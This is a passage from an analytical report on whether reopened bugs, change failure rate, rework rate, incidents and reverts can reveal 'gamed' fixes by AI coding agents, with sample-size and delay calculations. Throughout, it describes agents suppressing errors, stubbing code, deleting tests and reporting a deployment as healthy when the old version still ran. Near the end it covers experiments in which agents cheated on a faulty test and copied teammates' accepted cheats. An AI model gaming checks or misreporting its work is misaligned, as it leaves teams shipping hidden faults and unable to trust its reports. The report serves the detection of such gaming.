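A reopened bug report is potentially a more direct sign of a failed fix, because someone has looked at the original problem again and found it unsolved. Before coding agents, developers reopened roughly one resolved report in twenty. *Revisiting reopened bugs in open source software systems* (Tagra, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that developers had reopened 6.1% of 413,780 resolved bug reports from 589 Apache Software Foundation projects. On GitHub, *Technical Debt Management in OSS Projects* (2022) found a rate of 4.7% among 205,927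 ordinary issues in 24 repositories, and 6.3% for issues about technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that make later work harder.

Not every reopening means that a fix failed. Tagra and colleagues read 370 reopened reports from 47 of the projects and sorted the reasons:

| Reason for reopening | Share |
|---|---|
| The fix didn't work or caused another problem | 41% |
| The fix failed when developers combined it with the rest of the code, for instance by breaking the build or a test | 13% |
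| Someone needed to update a field in the report | 24% |
| Someone had misjudged the report, for instance as a duplicate or impossible to reproduce | 14% |
| No stated reason | 7% |

Some bugs are reopened only to update their records. In the Airavata project, a developer reopened a fixed bug just to change the name of the person assigned to it, then immediately closed it again. A team that counts reopenings should exclude cases like this, along with those created by automated accounts. *Fixing Outside the Box* (2025), a study of security issues, filtered out the automated reopenings and focused on issues that people had explicitly reopened after a long time. Most of those were reopened because the earlier fix was incomplete.

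A team looking for gamed fixes could more often tell from the record why a bug was reopened than why a change was reverted. Only 7% of the reopened reports lacked a reason, whereas Shimagaki and colleagues could find a reason for fewer than half of the reverts they studied.

Some of the reasons given for reopened bugs resemble gaming, although people rather than AI agents wrote the fixes. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened* (2012), Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues surveyed 358 Microsoft employees with experience of Windows bugs. One respondent described patches that treated only the symptoms because nobody had understood the cause. Another wrote that a developer with a poor bug report will guess and "fix *something* in order to make the bug go away".

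Reopenings can also be false alarms. Several employees mentioned testers who reopened a bug because their version of Windows didn't contain the fix yet. With coding agents, the fix could be missing because the agent misreported its work, as in the session where an agent said a fix was deployed while the old version was still running.

### Do bugs come back after an agent closes them?

No published study appears to have measured how often people reopen issues that an agent has fixed. The nearest research is *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), which follows 8,106 fixes by five agents only until someone merges or closes them, and *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which examines 306 fixes that developers rejected. Both list faulty or incomplete fixes among the reasons for rejection, so reviewers catch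 some bad fixes before merging them.

The older rates may not apply today, partly because issues now close differently. At Microsoft, the person who had opened a bug usually approved the solution before the report closed, according to Zimmermann and colleagues. On GitHub, an issue closes automatically when someone merges a linked pull request into the project's default branch, according to GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue*. The reporter may check the fix only afterwards, or never. A failed fix that the reporter would once have rejected before closure can now be recorded as a reopening, or not recorded at all.

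How often a bug is reopened depends a lot on who reported it. In the Windows data, people reopened customer-reported bugs 12% to 33% more often than the average bug. But in Windows 7, bugs from people who had never filed one before, or had never had one fixed, had the lowest reopening rates. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that such people lack the confidence to argue. A web shop customer who reports one problem and gets an automatic notice that the issue is closed may give up on the export.

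Customers can also file a new report and leave the old issue closed. Some developers prefer this, including one of the Microsoft employees, who wanted every bug to count as done once a fix had gone in, with any remaining problem tracked in a new report. It is unclear how often users file a new report after a failed fix. Tagra and colleagues cite earlier work in which duplicates made up almost a quarter of all bug reports in some projects, but many of those have nothing to do with a failed fix.

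Researchers should be able to make the missing measurement from GitHub's public records. They could take issues that closed when an agent's pull request merged, match them with issues closed by a human fix in the same project, and count how many in each group were reopened within, say, 90 days. They would also need to read why each issue was reopened and search for new reports of the same problem. If about 5% of issues are reopened, and 41% of those had a fix that didn't work, then about 2% of the issues fixed by humans would be reopened because the fix failed. By the usual calculation, researchers would need about 1,100 issues in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rate twice as high for agents. To look for gaming, they would also need the agents' session logs for the reopened issues.

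## Do change failure rate and incident counts expose gamed changes?

Reverts, follow-up fixes and reopened issues leave a record in a project's code or issue tracker. Change failure rate, rework rate and incident counts come from the running service, so they reflect what customers experience more directly but are harder to trace to an individual change.

### What the two rates count

The usual definitions come from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that has studied software delivery for more than a decade. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines both rates as shares of all deployments:

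change failure rate = deployments that need immediate intervention ÷ all deployments

rework rate = unplanned deployments that result from an incident in production ÷ all deployments

The intervention is usually a rollback, which restores the previous version, or a hotfix, a small urgent repair. Suppose the web shop makes 50 deployments in a month and one of them breaks all exports. The hotfix that evening is also a deployment, so of 51 deployments, one failed and one was rework. The change failure rate and the rework rate are both 2.0%. If the agent's first two hotfixes fail and the third works, the month has 53 deployments, of which three failed and three were unplanned repairs, and both rates rise to 5.7%.

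The rates differ when a fault surfaces late or the team repairs it without hurry.

| What happens to the faulty export | Change failure rate | Rework rate |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks all exports and the team ships a hotfix that evening | Counts | Counts |
| It breaks all exports and the team restores the previous version | Counts | Depends on whether the team treats a rollback as a deployment |
| A customer reports a crash three weeks later and the team ships an unplanned fix | Probably doesn't count, because the release needed no immediate intervention | Counts if the team treats the crash as an incident |
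| A customer reports an empty file and the fix goes out in the next planned release | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

According to Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, change failure rate did not correlate significantly with DORA's other measures in the first study, in 2014. The researchers later came to see it as a stand-in for the amount of rework a team has to do, and they added rework rate in 2024 to test that idea. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, describes change failure rate as a consistent outlier and notes that a team would normally have more unplanned deployments than outright failed ones. DORA now combines change failure rate and rework rate into a measure it calls instability.

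Few teams need exact figures to track their own trend, and Harvey suggests that a conversation or a short questionnaire may be a better start than connecting several data systems. DORA's survey also relies on estimates. In its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), 37.8% of respondents estimated that their change failure rate was above 16%, and 47.4% estimated the same for their rework rate.

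The survey's rework question measures the share of deployments in the last six months that were unplanned and addressed "a user-facing bug", which is broader than an incident. An empty export file is a user-facing bug even if the service never goes down. The question could therefore capture some gamed changes that a strict reading of the definition would exclude, if the team ships the repair separately and the respondent remembers it.

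### One deployment can contain many changes

Both rates count deployments, while an agent's work arrives as pull requests. A team may deploy each pull request as soon as it merges, or collect 50 of them into a weekly release. If each change has a chance p of causing a failure, independently of the others, a deployment of k changes fails with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, the change failure rate is 1% for a team that deploys changes one at a time, 9.6% for a team that deploys ten at a time and 39.5% for a team that deploys 50 at a time, even though their code is equally good. Partly for this reason, Harvey advises against blending the rates of different teams or comparing very different applications.

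The team also logs a failed deployment once, however many faulty changes it contained. If a gamed change and an accidental bug break the same release, the team counts one failure, just as it would if the gamed change had been sound. When a release of 50 changes fails, any of the 50 could be at fault until somebody finds the cause.

### Failures can double while the rate falls

Suppose a team takes on coding agents and its deployments rise from 200 to 600 a month. Failed deployments rise from 8 to 16.

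| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments per month | 200 | 600 |
| Failed deployments per month | 8 | 16 |
| Change failure rate | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Average time between failures | 3.8 days | 1.9 days |

A manager who looks only at the change failure rate sees it fall by a third, while customers see twice as many failures. If the original 200 deployments still produce eight failures, the 400 new ones produce the other eight, a rate of 2%. Agents would then look twice as reliable as the people they work with, even though the service has become less reliable.

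The change failure rate can fall without any change in the code. If the team had only split each of its 200 deployments into three smaller ones, with the same eight failures, its rate would have dropped to 1.3%. Smaller deployments are easier to understand and undo, but this drop would come only from counting more deployments. Harvey warns that teams may game these measures once managers turn them into goals, and adding trivial deployments would be an easy way to do it.

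The count of failures is no better at detecting hidden faults, since it falls when an agent replaces a crash with an empty file.

A higher volume of code changes can strain a service, as Spotify found. Its monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, which led it to review its reliability controls, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, who heads technology and platforms at Spotify, lists four areas that tested the company at once, leaves "AI slop" off the list, and blames the pace of change. This is a company's account of its own code, but it is consistent with simple arithmetic, since doubling the number of changes doubles the expected number of failures if the chance of failure stays the same.

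### What DORA's surveys found

DORA's 2024 survey linked a 25% increase in AI adoption to an estimated 7.2% increase in instability and a 1.5% decrease in throughput, the speed and volume of delivery. The 2025 survey, which drew nearly 5,000 responses between 13 June and 21 July, found that throughput and instability both rose with AI adoption.

The 7.2% applies to a combined score, so it doesn't mean that 7.2 more deployments in every hundred failed. The 2025 report plots its estimates on a standardized scale that ends at 0.20, which suggests that the average effect on each of its ten outcomes, including instability, is modest.

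DORA measured adoption by asking respondents how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. It then compared people with similar traits, environments and processes. This design can't establish causation. For example, a team with an unstable product and a backlog of urgent repairs might turn to AI because of the pressure.

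The survey also provides little evidence about coding agents. In mid-2025, 61% of respondents never used AI in agent mode, in which, according to DORA, the AI works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight. Most of the AI use reflected in the result was chat and code completion.

People who used AI more reported both better code and more instability. DORA's explanation is that AI helps people write code, while stability depends on testing, release processes and other parts of the organisation that have not caught up. Another possibility is that some AI-written code looks good but has hidden faults, which could come from gaming or from honest mistakes.

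DORA tested whether teams could accept more failures if AI also let them repair the damage faster. It found no evidence that instability did less harm where AI adoption was higher, and instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a framework for estimating financial returns. It draws on the 2025 research, not a new survey. In its sample calculator, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime, according to InfoQ (2026). The rise is an assumption that users can replace with their own figures.

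Even if the assumption is right, most teams could not confirm it from their own records. By the usual sample-size calculation, a team would need about 8,100 deployments before adopting AI and as many afterwards for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in change failure rate from 5% to 6%. At 200 deployments a month, each period would last more than three years. A rise caused by gaming would be just as hard to detect, since gamed changes affect the rate only in proportion to their share of deployments.

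### What Faros's records show

A much larger figure, a 242% rise in incidents per pull request, often appears next to DORA's name. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post, attributes it to DORA's 2026 report, along with a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. Both figures match results from Faros AI, a company that sells software for analysing engineering data. DORA's five delivery measures don't include incidents per pull request. The two organisations' findings are easy to confuse because Faros also writes about DORA's work. For instance, Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* presents its own finding of 98% more merged pull requests beside DORA's survey results.

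Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses about two years of telemetry, instead of survey answers, from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters of lowest AI use with the two of highest use. It published only measures that correlated significantly with AI use and had data from at least six companies.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
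| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Reopened tickets, as a percentage of tickets | +12.6% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% |
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16.2% |

The first two rows don't fit the last one. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% while incidents per pull request more than tripled, the number of pull requests must have fallen by about 54%. But the number merged per developer rose by 16.2%. Unless teams shrank by more than half, these percentages can't all describe the same typical team.

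The figures most likely differ because they come from different sets of companies and because a few extreme teams pull up the average. A team that goes from one incident per 1,000 pull requests to ten has a 900% rise, which can outweigh small changes at many other teams. Dividing the rise in monthly incidents by the rise in merged pull requests gives an increase of about 36% in incidents per pull request. That may be closer to what an ordinary team experienced, though these two figures may also come from different teams.

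The ratio divides the number of incidents by the number of merged pull requests without linking any incident to a change, though Faros reads it as the probability that a merged pull request leads to an incident. Incident systems also record failures that no recent change caused, such as a power cut at a data centre. DORA narrowed its measure of recovery time in 2023 to exclude such failures, as Harvey describes.

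The newer results in Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) are very different. In the latest 12 months of data, incidents per pull request rose by only 14.5%, while monthly incidents rose by 125.4%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests nearly doubled, so most of the additional incidents would come from there being more pull requests. The average pull request also grew by 71.8%. If these figures cover the same teams, incidents per changed line fell by about a third.

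In the earlier report, agents independently wrote and submitted less than 1% of pull requests, but they may have written a larger share of the code. Faros attributes much of the rise in accepted AI code, from 20% to 60%, to tools such as Cursor and Claude Code running in agent mode, where a developer starts the task and submits the result. The published figures don't separate this work from simple code completion, or gamed changes from sound ones.

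### Why the company figures disagree

New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 technology leaders about AI-generated code. According to Faros's summary of the results, 78% said production incidents had increased, although 94% rated AI-generated code higher than human code at review.

DX, which sells measurement software, uses change failure percentage as one of its measures of AI's impact. It has reported that companies' rates became more volatile around a benchmark of 4%. Mergify, whose product automates merging, found that AI-assisted changes broke the main branch in 1.9% of merges, compared with 4.4% for other changes.

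| Source | What it compares | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, 2025 | People who use AI more or less | Estimated instability | Higher with more AI use |
| Faros, March 2026 | The same teams at low and high AI use | Incidents per pull request | Up 242.7% |
| Faros, later data | Change over the latest 12 months of data | Incidents per pull request | Up 14.5% |
| New Relic | Leaders' accounts of their own companies | Production incidents | 78% report a rise |

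These results aren't directly comparable. New Relic's 78% is the share of leaders who reported more incidents, not the size of the increase. Faros's first figure covers teams' move from low to high AI use, and its second covers the period after that move.

DORA and Faros agree on the main point, that instability rises with AI use, but disagree about whether good engineering practice protects a team. DORA concludes that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. Faros found the same deterioration in strong and weak organisations, and argues that surveys record how developers feel while problems build up elsewhere. That criticism is only partly fair, because DORA also asks about failed and unplanned deployments.

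DORA found that delivery throughput rose with AI use, but Faros found 11.7% fewer deployments per week among the tenth of its dataset with deployment records. If those teams also merged 16.2% more pull requests per developer, each deployment would contain about a third more changes. A team that went from ten to 13 changes per deployment, each with a 1% chance of causing a failure, would see its change failure rate rise from 9.6% to 12.2% even if its code quality stayed the same. Larger deployments could therefore explain some of the instability that people associate with AI.

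Faros and New Relic sell ways to measure or monitor the problem, and Google, which runs DORA, sells AI coding tools, so none of them is a neutral observer. The drop in Faros's figure from 242.7% to 14.5% is a stronger reason for caution, because it shows how much a headline figure can change between two datasets from the same company.

### What an incident report can establish

A detailed incident report could in principle show which change caused a failure and how that change came about, which a failure rate cannot. But people may assume that AI was involved before anyone has checked. In October 2025, Amazon's DynamoDB database service failed, and the disruption spread through Amazon's cloud platform. The published cause was a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations, in the automated system that manages network addresses. The fault erased the service's address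 for an entire region. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, uses the case to warn against blaming every outage on a language model, since the cause was a defect in automation, not AI-written code.

There are also first-hand accounts of damage by AI tools, but they give less detail. In the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, the software author Gene Kim describes problems from using AI, including "silently deleted tests", broken functionality and deleted production data. Kim also writes that he and a co-author, Steve Yegge, found cases of outages and deleted code repositories in their work together. The deleted tests are the closest of these to gaming, but Kim doesn't say whether they led to any of the outages.

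An agent can delete production data with a single command, without anyone merging or deploying a change. The team would log an incident, but its change failure rate would stay the same because no deployment failed. A count of "AI incidents" that mixes such accidents with faulty merged code would be a poor measure of gamed changes, even if every report were accurate.

To connect an incident with gaming, a report would need evidence that the agent's change caused the failure and that the change was gamed, not just faulty. Knowing that an AI tool wrote the code isn't enough to establish either point. As with reverts, showing that the change was gamed usually requires the agent's session log.

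### Which gamed changes would cause an incident

A deployment normally counts as a failure only if it makes the service worse. This excludes many gamed bug fixes, because they leave the bug as it was. For example, if a fix for crashing exports has no effect, the exports crash as often as before.

The exception is a fix for an outage already in progress. Suppose exports fail for everyone at 18:00. At 18:30 the team deploys an agent's hotfix that only suppresses the error, the health check passes and the engineer on duty closes the incident. Customers then complain about empty files, and the team deploys a working fix at 20:30. The recorded recovery time may be 30 minutes, when the real time was two and a half hours. If the team links the two repairs, it can correct the recovery time and count the first hotfix as a failed deployment.

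New or rewritten code on a busy path is much more likely to cause an incident. An agent might rewrite the checkout so that it handles the three currencies in the tests and crashes on all others. Customers would find the fault within hours, and the lost sales would justify an emergency release. A faked software package, as in Matter's experiments, could also stop a program from starting. Change failure rate and incident counts are best at detecting obvious failures like these.

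Some gamed changes do serious harm while the service appears healthy. If a stub in the payment code approves every card, the checkout seems to work and error rates fall. The shop discovers the problem when its bank records don't match its orders. Whether this counts as an incident depends on the company's rules, since some teams log only service interruptions and others include financial loss and security breaches.

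Suppressed errors can turn many small failures into one large one. If a backup routine hides that it can't write to the disk, the team doesn't get the minor alerts and learns that it has no backups only when it needs to restore one. The incident report may then name the disk failure as the cause and list the missing backup as a contributing factor.

Weakened tests and unused code don't cause incidents by themselves, and a false report of a deployment can lower the change failure rate. In the case Yang and colleagues describe, the agent reported a healthy deployment while the old version was still running. If the new version never went live, it can't have failed in production, but a team that trusts the agent's report still adds a successful deployment to the rate's denominator.

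Most gamed changes would therefore never cause an incident, but the ones that do are relatively easy to identify. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 merged changes are gamed, as in the earlier examples, and that 2% of those cause an incident, compared with 0.4% of the rest. The team would have 48 incidents, ten of them from gamed changes. Engineers who review an incident already look for its cause, so reading the agent's session log adds little work, but they would still miss the 490 gamed changes that caused no incident.

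## How long does each measure take to give a warning?

The wait for a warning has three parts: the time until someone notices the fault, the time until the team's records show it, and the time until there are enough cases to distinguish a real rise from chance. A release that breaks the checkout can lead to an incident report the same evening, while a stub that nobody calls may never leave a record. Most gamed changes fall somewhere between these two cases.

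Suppose the agent's change to the web shop's export merges on 1 March. A customer first exports an order without an address on 20 April, but doesn't notice the empty file and complain until 10 June. The maintainer merges a repair on 24 June. The first delay, from merge to complaint, is 101 days, and the second, from complaint to repair, is 14. A study that follows changes for 90 days, as Kraishan's did for reverts, would count this change as sound. Even after the repair, a single case can't show whether the agent's work has become worse.

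### How long faults stay hidden

The Linux kernel has unusually good records of old faults because developers who fix a bug often name the commit that caused it. Qu (2026) collected 125,183 of these records in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*. The average time from the faulty commit to the fix was 2.1 years, but the median was only 0.7 years because a minority of very old bugs raises the average. Of all the bugs, 13.5% lasted at least five years. These times are measured up to the fix, so they combine the first two delays.

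How long a bug lasts depends on how it fails. Bugs where the program uses a missing value, which usually cause a crash, lasted a median of 0.7 years, compared with 2.6 years for race conditions, which need unlucky timing. Incomplete fixes in the kernel have also gone unnoticed for a long time. In January 2024, a developer added a missing check to the network filter and noted that they had not managed to crash the old code. A year later, a security researcher found a way around the check, and the project needed a second fix.

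Security flaws last longer still. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated lifetimes for 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The average was about four years, ranging from about two in the browser Chromium to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which gives a simple formula:

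share fixed within time t = 1 − e^(−t ÷ average lifetime)

When the flaws last four years on average, developers fix about 6% of them within 90 days and 22% within a year, and half last longer than 2.8 years. The true shares are lower because the data omit flaws that nobody has found. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) also estimated about four years, using a method it describes as likely to overstate the time. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, half of the flaws remained unfixed for more than a year.

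Ordinary bugs can surface much sooner. *Mining Bug Repositories for Multi-Fault Programs* (2024) found that bugs in its Java and Python projects usually lasted one to two weeks, although most projects had at least one that lasted more than 100 days. These are lower estimates, because a bug may be present in versions where the paper's method didn't detect it. Gamed changes probably fall towards the slow end of this range, because they have already passed the visible tests.

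More testing doesn't always shorten the wait. *SyzRetrospector* (2024) examined 20 bugs found by Syzbot, a system that automatically tests the Linux kernel with generated inputs. On average, a bug was in the kernel for 405 days before Syzbot found it, but Syzbot could have found it only during the last 74. Before then, another bug might have blocked the path to it, or the testing tool might have been unable to produce the right input. Some bugs became reachable only when developers changed other kernel code. Similarly, a stub in the web shop could stay hidden until a new feature calls it.

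### From discovery to a record

Once someone has noticed a fault, a fix usually follows within days or months rather than years. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites earlier research in which maintainers of JavaScript packages took an average of 11 days to fix reported vulnerabilities. It also cites a study in which 26.4% of security issues still had no patch 30 days after public disclosure. Security problems tend to get priority, so a fault such as an empty spreadsheet could easily take longer to fix.

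The measures also record a fault at different points. A reopened bug enters the records when the customer complains, but a revert or follow-up fix appears only after a developer acts. In the web shop, the difference is two weeks. A team with a long backlog could know about a fault for months before its count of fixes changes.

### How long agents' problems remain in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that AI coding tools had introduced into 6,299 public repositories. They compared the code before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits using static-analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns without running the program. They then checked whether each new problem remained in the latest version of the project.

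Of 464,900 problems they could track, 22.7% remained. The share barely depended on age:

| Time since the commit | Problems still present |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

The figures fit a pattern in which most such problems disappear within weeks and the rest stay. If developers removed them at a steady pace, the oldest group would have far fewer left than the newest. This is only a rough reading, because the groups contain different commits.

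These figures also describe mostly minor problems. Code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain, made up 89.3% of everything the tools found. A problem can also disappear because someone deleted the code for another reason. The automatic judgement of whether a problem remained was right in about 85% of the cases two researchers checked. The study has no human-written code for comparison. The study's most relevant finding for gamed changes is that the most common problem was broad exception handling, which catches every error at once and can hide failures.

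Individual cases don't always follow the expected order. In the web archiving tool ArchiveBox, Claude Code wrote code that silently ignored any failure to load a data file, and the project fixed it within hours. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin used a variable that didn't exist, so the program failed whenever it reached that line, and this was fixed only after 42 days. A network request that Devin wrote without a time limit in December 2024 was still in the project's code when Liu and colleagues checked.

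### Why the newest code looks safest

Faults that are found late distort any comparison between old and new code. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month, 40 of them faulty, and each month it finds and repairs a fifth of the faults that remain. Its measured failure rate would be 3.7% for changes made a year ago, 3.0% for those made six months ago and 0.8% for last month's. The rate would seem to have fallen by more than three quarters, although the true rate was 4% throughout.

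Qu's kernel data show the same effect. Bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, and those from 2022 lasted 0.8 years, but a bug from 2022 could have lasted at most four years by January 2026. Qu considers it fairer to compare the share found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%. This share is also biased because it counts only bugs already found, and it will fall as more bugs from 2022 are found later.

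In *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021) used more than 4,000 defects from 19 Apache Software Foundation projects to study how late-discovered defects affect software that predicts where bugs are. In BookKeeper, a storage system, one file appeared free of defects in releases seven and eight, and its defect was found only after release 11. A program trained on the earlier records would have learned that the file was sound. When the researchers dropped files from the latest release that had no known defects, the programs became about 30% better at finding defective files. A team could likewise treat recent changes without a recorded failure as unknown instead of good.

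Waiting longer reveals more bugs but doesn't show how many remain. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, looked at bugs already present in 17 projects at a fixed starting date. Maintainers fixed 2,445 of them by June 2026, and 1,049 of those fixes came in the second half of the follow-up. The paper treats 2,445 as a lower bound on the number of bugs present at the start, and its data don't provide an upper bound.

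The usual remedy is to follow every change for the same length of time, for example 30 days. The comparison is then fair for early failures, but it misses later ones and excludes the newest changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had to drop 67 of their 130 Claude Code pull requests because the pull requests had merged too recently. An equal window can also favour the group whose faults take longer to surface. If agents' faults were mostly hidden errors and people's were mostly crashes, agents would look better at 30 days than after a year.

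Agent code is often newer than the human code around it and has had less time to be changed, so a simple count of unmodified lines tends to favour it. In Xia and Miller's study, 75.8% of agent-written lines were still unmodified at the end, compared with 65.6% of human-written lines. That advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for each line's age and project.

### How many changes it takes to detect a rise

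The third delay depends on how often the outcome happens and how large a rise the team wants to detect. The standard formula for comparing two percentages, p1 and p2, gives the number of changes needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)] ÷ (p2 − p1)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

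In the earlier invented example, gaming in 5% of changes raised the revert rate from 0.40% to 0.58%. To detect that rise, a team needs:

n = 7.84 × (0.00398 + 0.00577) ÷ 0.0018² ≈ 23,600 changes in each group

Verified follow-up fixes are more common than reverts. The rate is 2.34% for human changes and 3.68% for agent changes, and detecting that gap takes about 2,550 changes in each group. At these sample sizes, the revert comparison would include about 94 reverts in one group and 137 in the other, and the fix comparison about 60 and 94 fixes. Both comparisons therefore need roughly a hundred bad outcomes per group, and collecting that many reverts takes many more changes because reverts are so rare.

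The table converts these numbers into time for a small team that merges 40 agent changes a week and a large company that merges 4,000. It assumes that both have enough earlier changes to use as the comparison group. The totals include 90 days of follow-up for reverts and 30 days for fixes.

| Rise to detect | Small team | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts, 0.40% to 0.58% | 603 weeks (more than 11 years) | 19 weeks |
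| Verified fixes, 2.34% to 3.68% | 68 weeks | 5 weeks |

The large company spends most of the wait on follow-up, while the small team spends nearly all of it merging enough changes. A very long and stable record of earlier changes would reduce the number of new changes needed for the revert measure to about 10,900, but the small team would still need more than five years to merge that many.

The real numbers are likely to be higher. The formula assumes that changes are independent, but one bad week or difficult project can produce several failures together. It also assumes that the team tests the data once, at a point chosen in advance. A team that checks every Monday and stops at the first significant result will have more than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

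A difference in a more frequent outcome takes fewer changes to detect. In Greptile's data, Gupta counted how often someone other than a pull request's author edited one of its files within seven days. This happened after 10.0% of human pull requests, 5.7% of Codex's and 13.5% of Devin's. About 1,300 pull requests in each group would be enough to detect the gap between humans and Devin. But like other churn counts, this one includes many edits that don't fix anything.

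The table below compares the measures. "Measured" means a study observed the value, though often in only a few projects, and "estimated" covers assumptions and invented examples. Every value in the last column is calculated with the formula.

| Measure | Typical delay | Base rate | Rise to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | 1 to 6 days if people close to the change find the fault, 22 to 83 if users do (measured) | 0.27% of human pull requests (measured) | 0.40% to 0.58% (estimated) | 23,600 changes |
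| File edited again by another author | Up to 7 days, by definition | 10.0% (measured) | To 13.5% (measured) | 1,300 changes |
| Follow-up fix | Within a week for half of the fixes made in 30 days (measured) | 2.34% (measured) | To 3.68% (measured) | 2,550 changes |
| Corrective maintenance | Fastest in the first few weeks (measured) | 2.7% of lines within 180 days (measured) | To 4.0% (measured) | At least 3,000 lines, and far more because lines change together |
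| Reopened bug, failed fixes only | Weeks to months (estimated) | 2% of fixed issues (estimated) | To 4% (estimated) | 1,100 issues |
| Change failure rate | Hours to days (estimated) | 5% of deployments (estimated) | To 6% (estimated) | Just over 8,100 deployments |
| Rework rate | Days to weeks (estimated) | 5% of deployments (estimated) | To 6% (estimated) | Just over 8,100 deployments |
| Incident | Hours to days for obvious failures (estimated) | 0.40% of changes (estimated) | To 0.48% (estimated) | 107,000 changes |

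In the table, the rise for follow-up fixes is the whole gap between agents and humans, whatever its cause, while the rises for reverts and incidents are what gaming in 5% of changes would add in the earlier examples. If 5% of changes were gamed and developers repaired a fifth of those within 30 days, the rate of follow-up fixes would rise from 2.34% to 3.22%, which would take about 5,400 changes to detect. For churn, measured as code rewritten within two weeks, the earlier assumptions give a rise from 10% to 10.5%, which would take about 58,000 changes to detect. Churn is known sooner than most measures for any single change, but it is among the slowest to reveal gaming in an average.

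A small team can learn of gaming from a single revert, without waiting for a statistically significant average. In the revert example, developers revert 20 gamed changes out of every 10,000 merged, or one in 500. At 40 merged changes a week, the first such revert would come after about 12 weeks on average. If someone then reads the agent's session log, the team learns that gaming has happened, though not how common it is.

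### What can happen before the warning

New models can arrive before these averages show a change. In November, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, and Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan had results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December. If the small team moves to a new model every 13 weeks, it merges 520 changes with each one. With that many changes, it could reliably detect a rise in follow-up fixes only if the rate went from 2.34% to at least about 5.75%. The team would probably not detect a smaller rise before replacing the model. Published research can take longer still. Kraishan's study, which appeared in September 2026, covers pull requests from no later than July 2025.

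Companies keep merging agent-written code while they wait for a warning. Greptile's customers merged about 243,000 agent pull requests in the month to 14 April 2026. At that rate, they would merge roughly 700,000 over a 90-day follow-up. The share of merged pull requests with signs of full AI authorship rose from 0.86% in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026. If 5% of changes are gamed, the large company in the example merges about 3,800 gamed changes during the 19 weeks it needs to detect the rise in reverts.

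Some of those changes could also influence other agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each contained one wrong test, so correct code always failed. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of code their teammates had submitted, usually labeled with whether an automatic check had accepted it.

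When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and showed each agent unlabelled code from six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. A cheat merged into a repository could set a similar example, because agents read existing code and a merged change has evidently been accepted.

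Undoing an acceptance had only a limited effect on copying. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheater, which is the closest the experiments come to a revert, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 82% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it carried no label. Reverts and follow-up fixes arrive only after the merge, so they may come too late to prevent much of the copying.

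The results are weaker for agents that move on to other work, as they usually would in a real project. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Most experiments also used only GPT-5.6 Luna and began with a planted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

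Copying would make the eventual rise larger and easier to detect. If the share of gamed changes in the revert example rose from 5% to 30%, the revert rate would increase from 0.58% to 1.48%, and a team would need only about 2,000 changes in each group to detect the increase. The small team would still take 49 weeks to merge them.

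## Can a later failure be traced to an agent's change?

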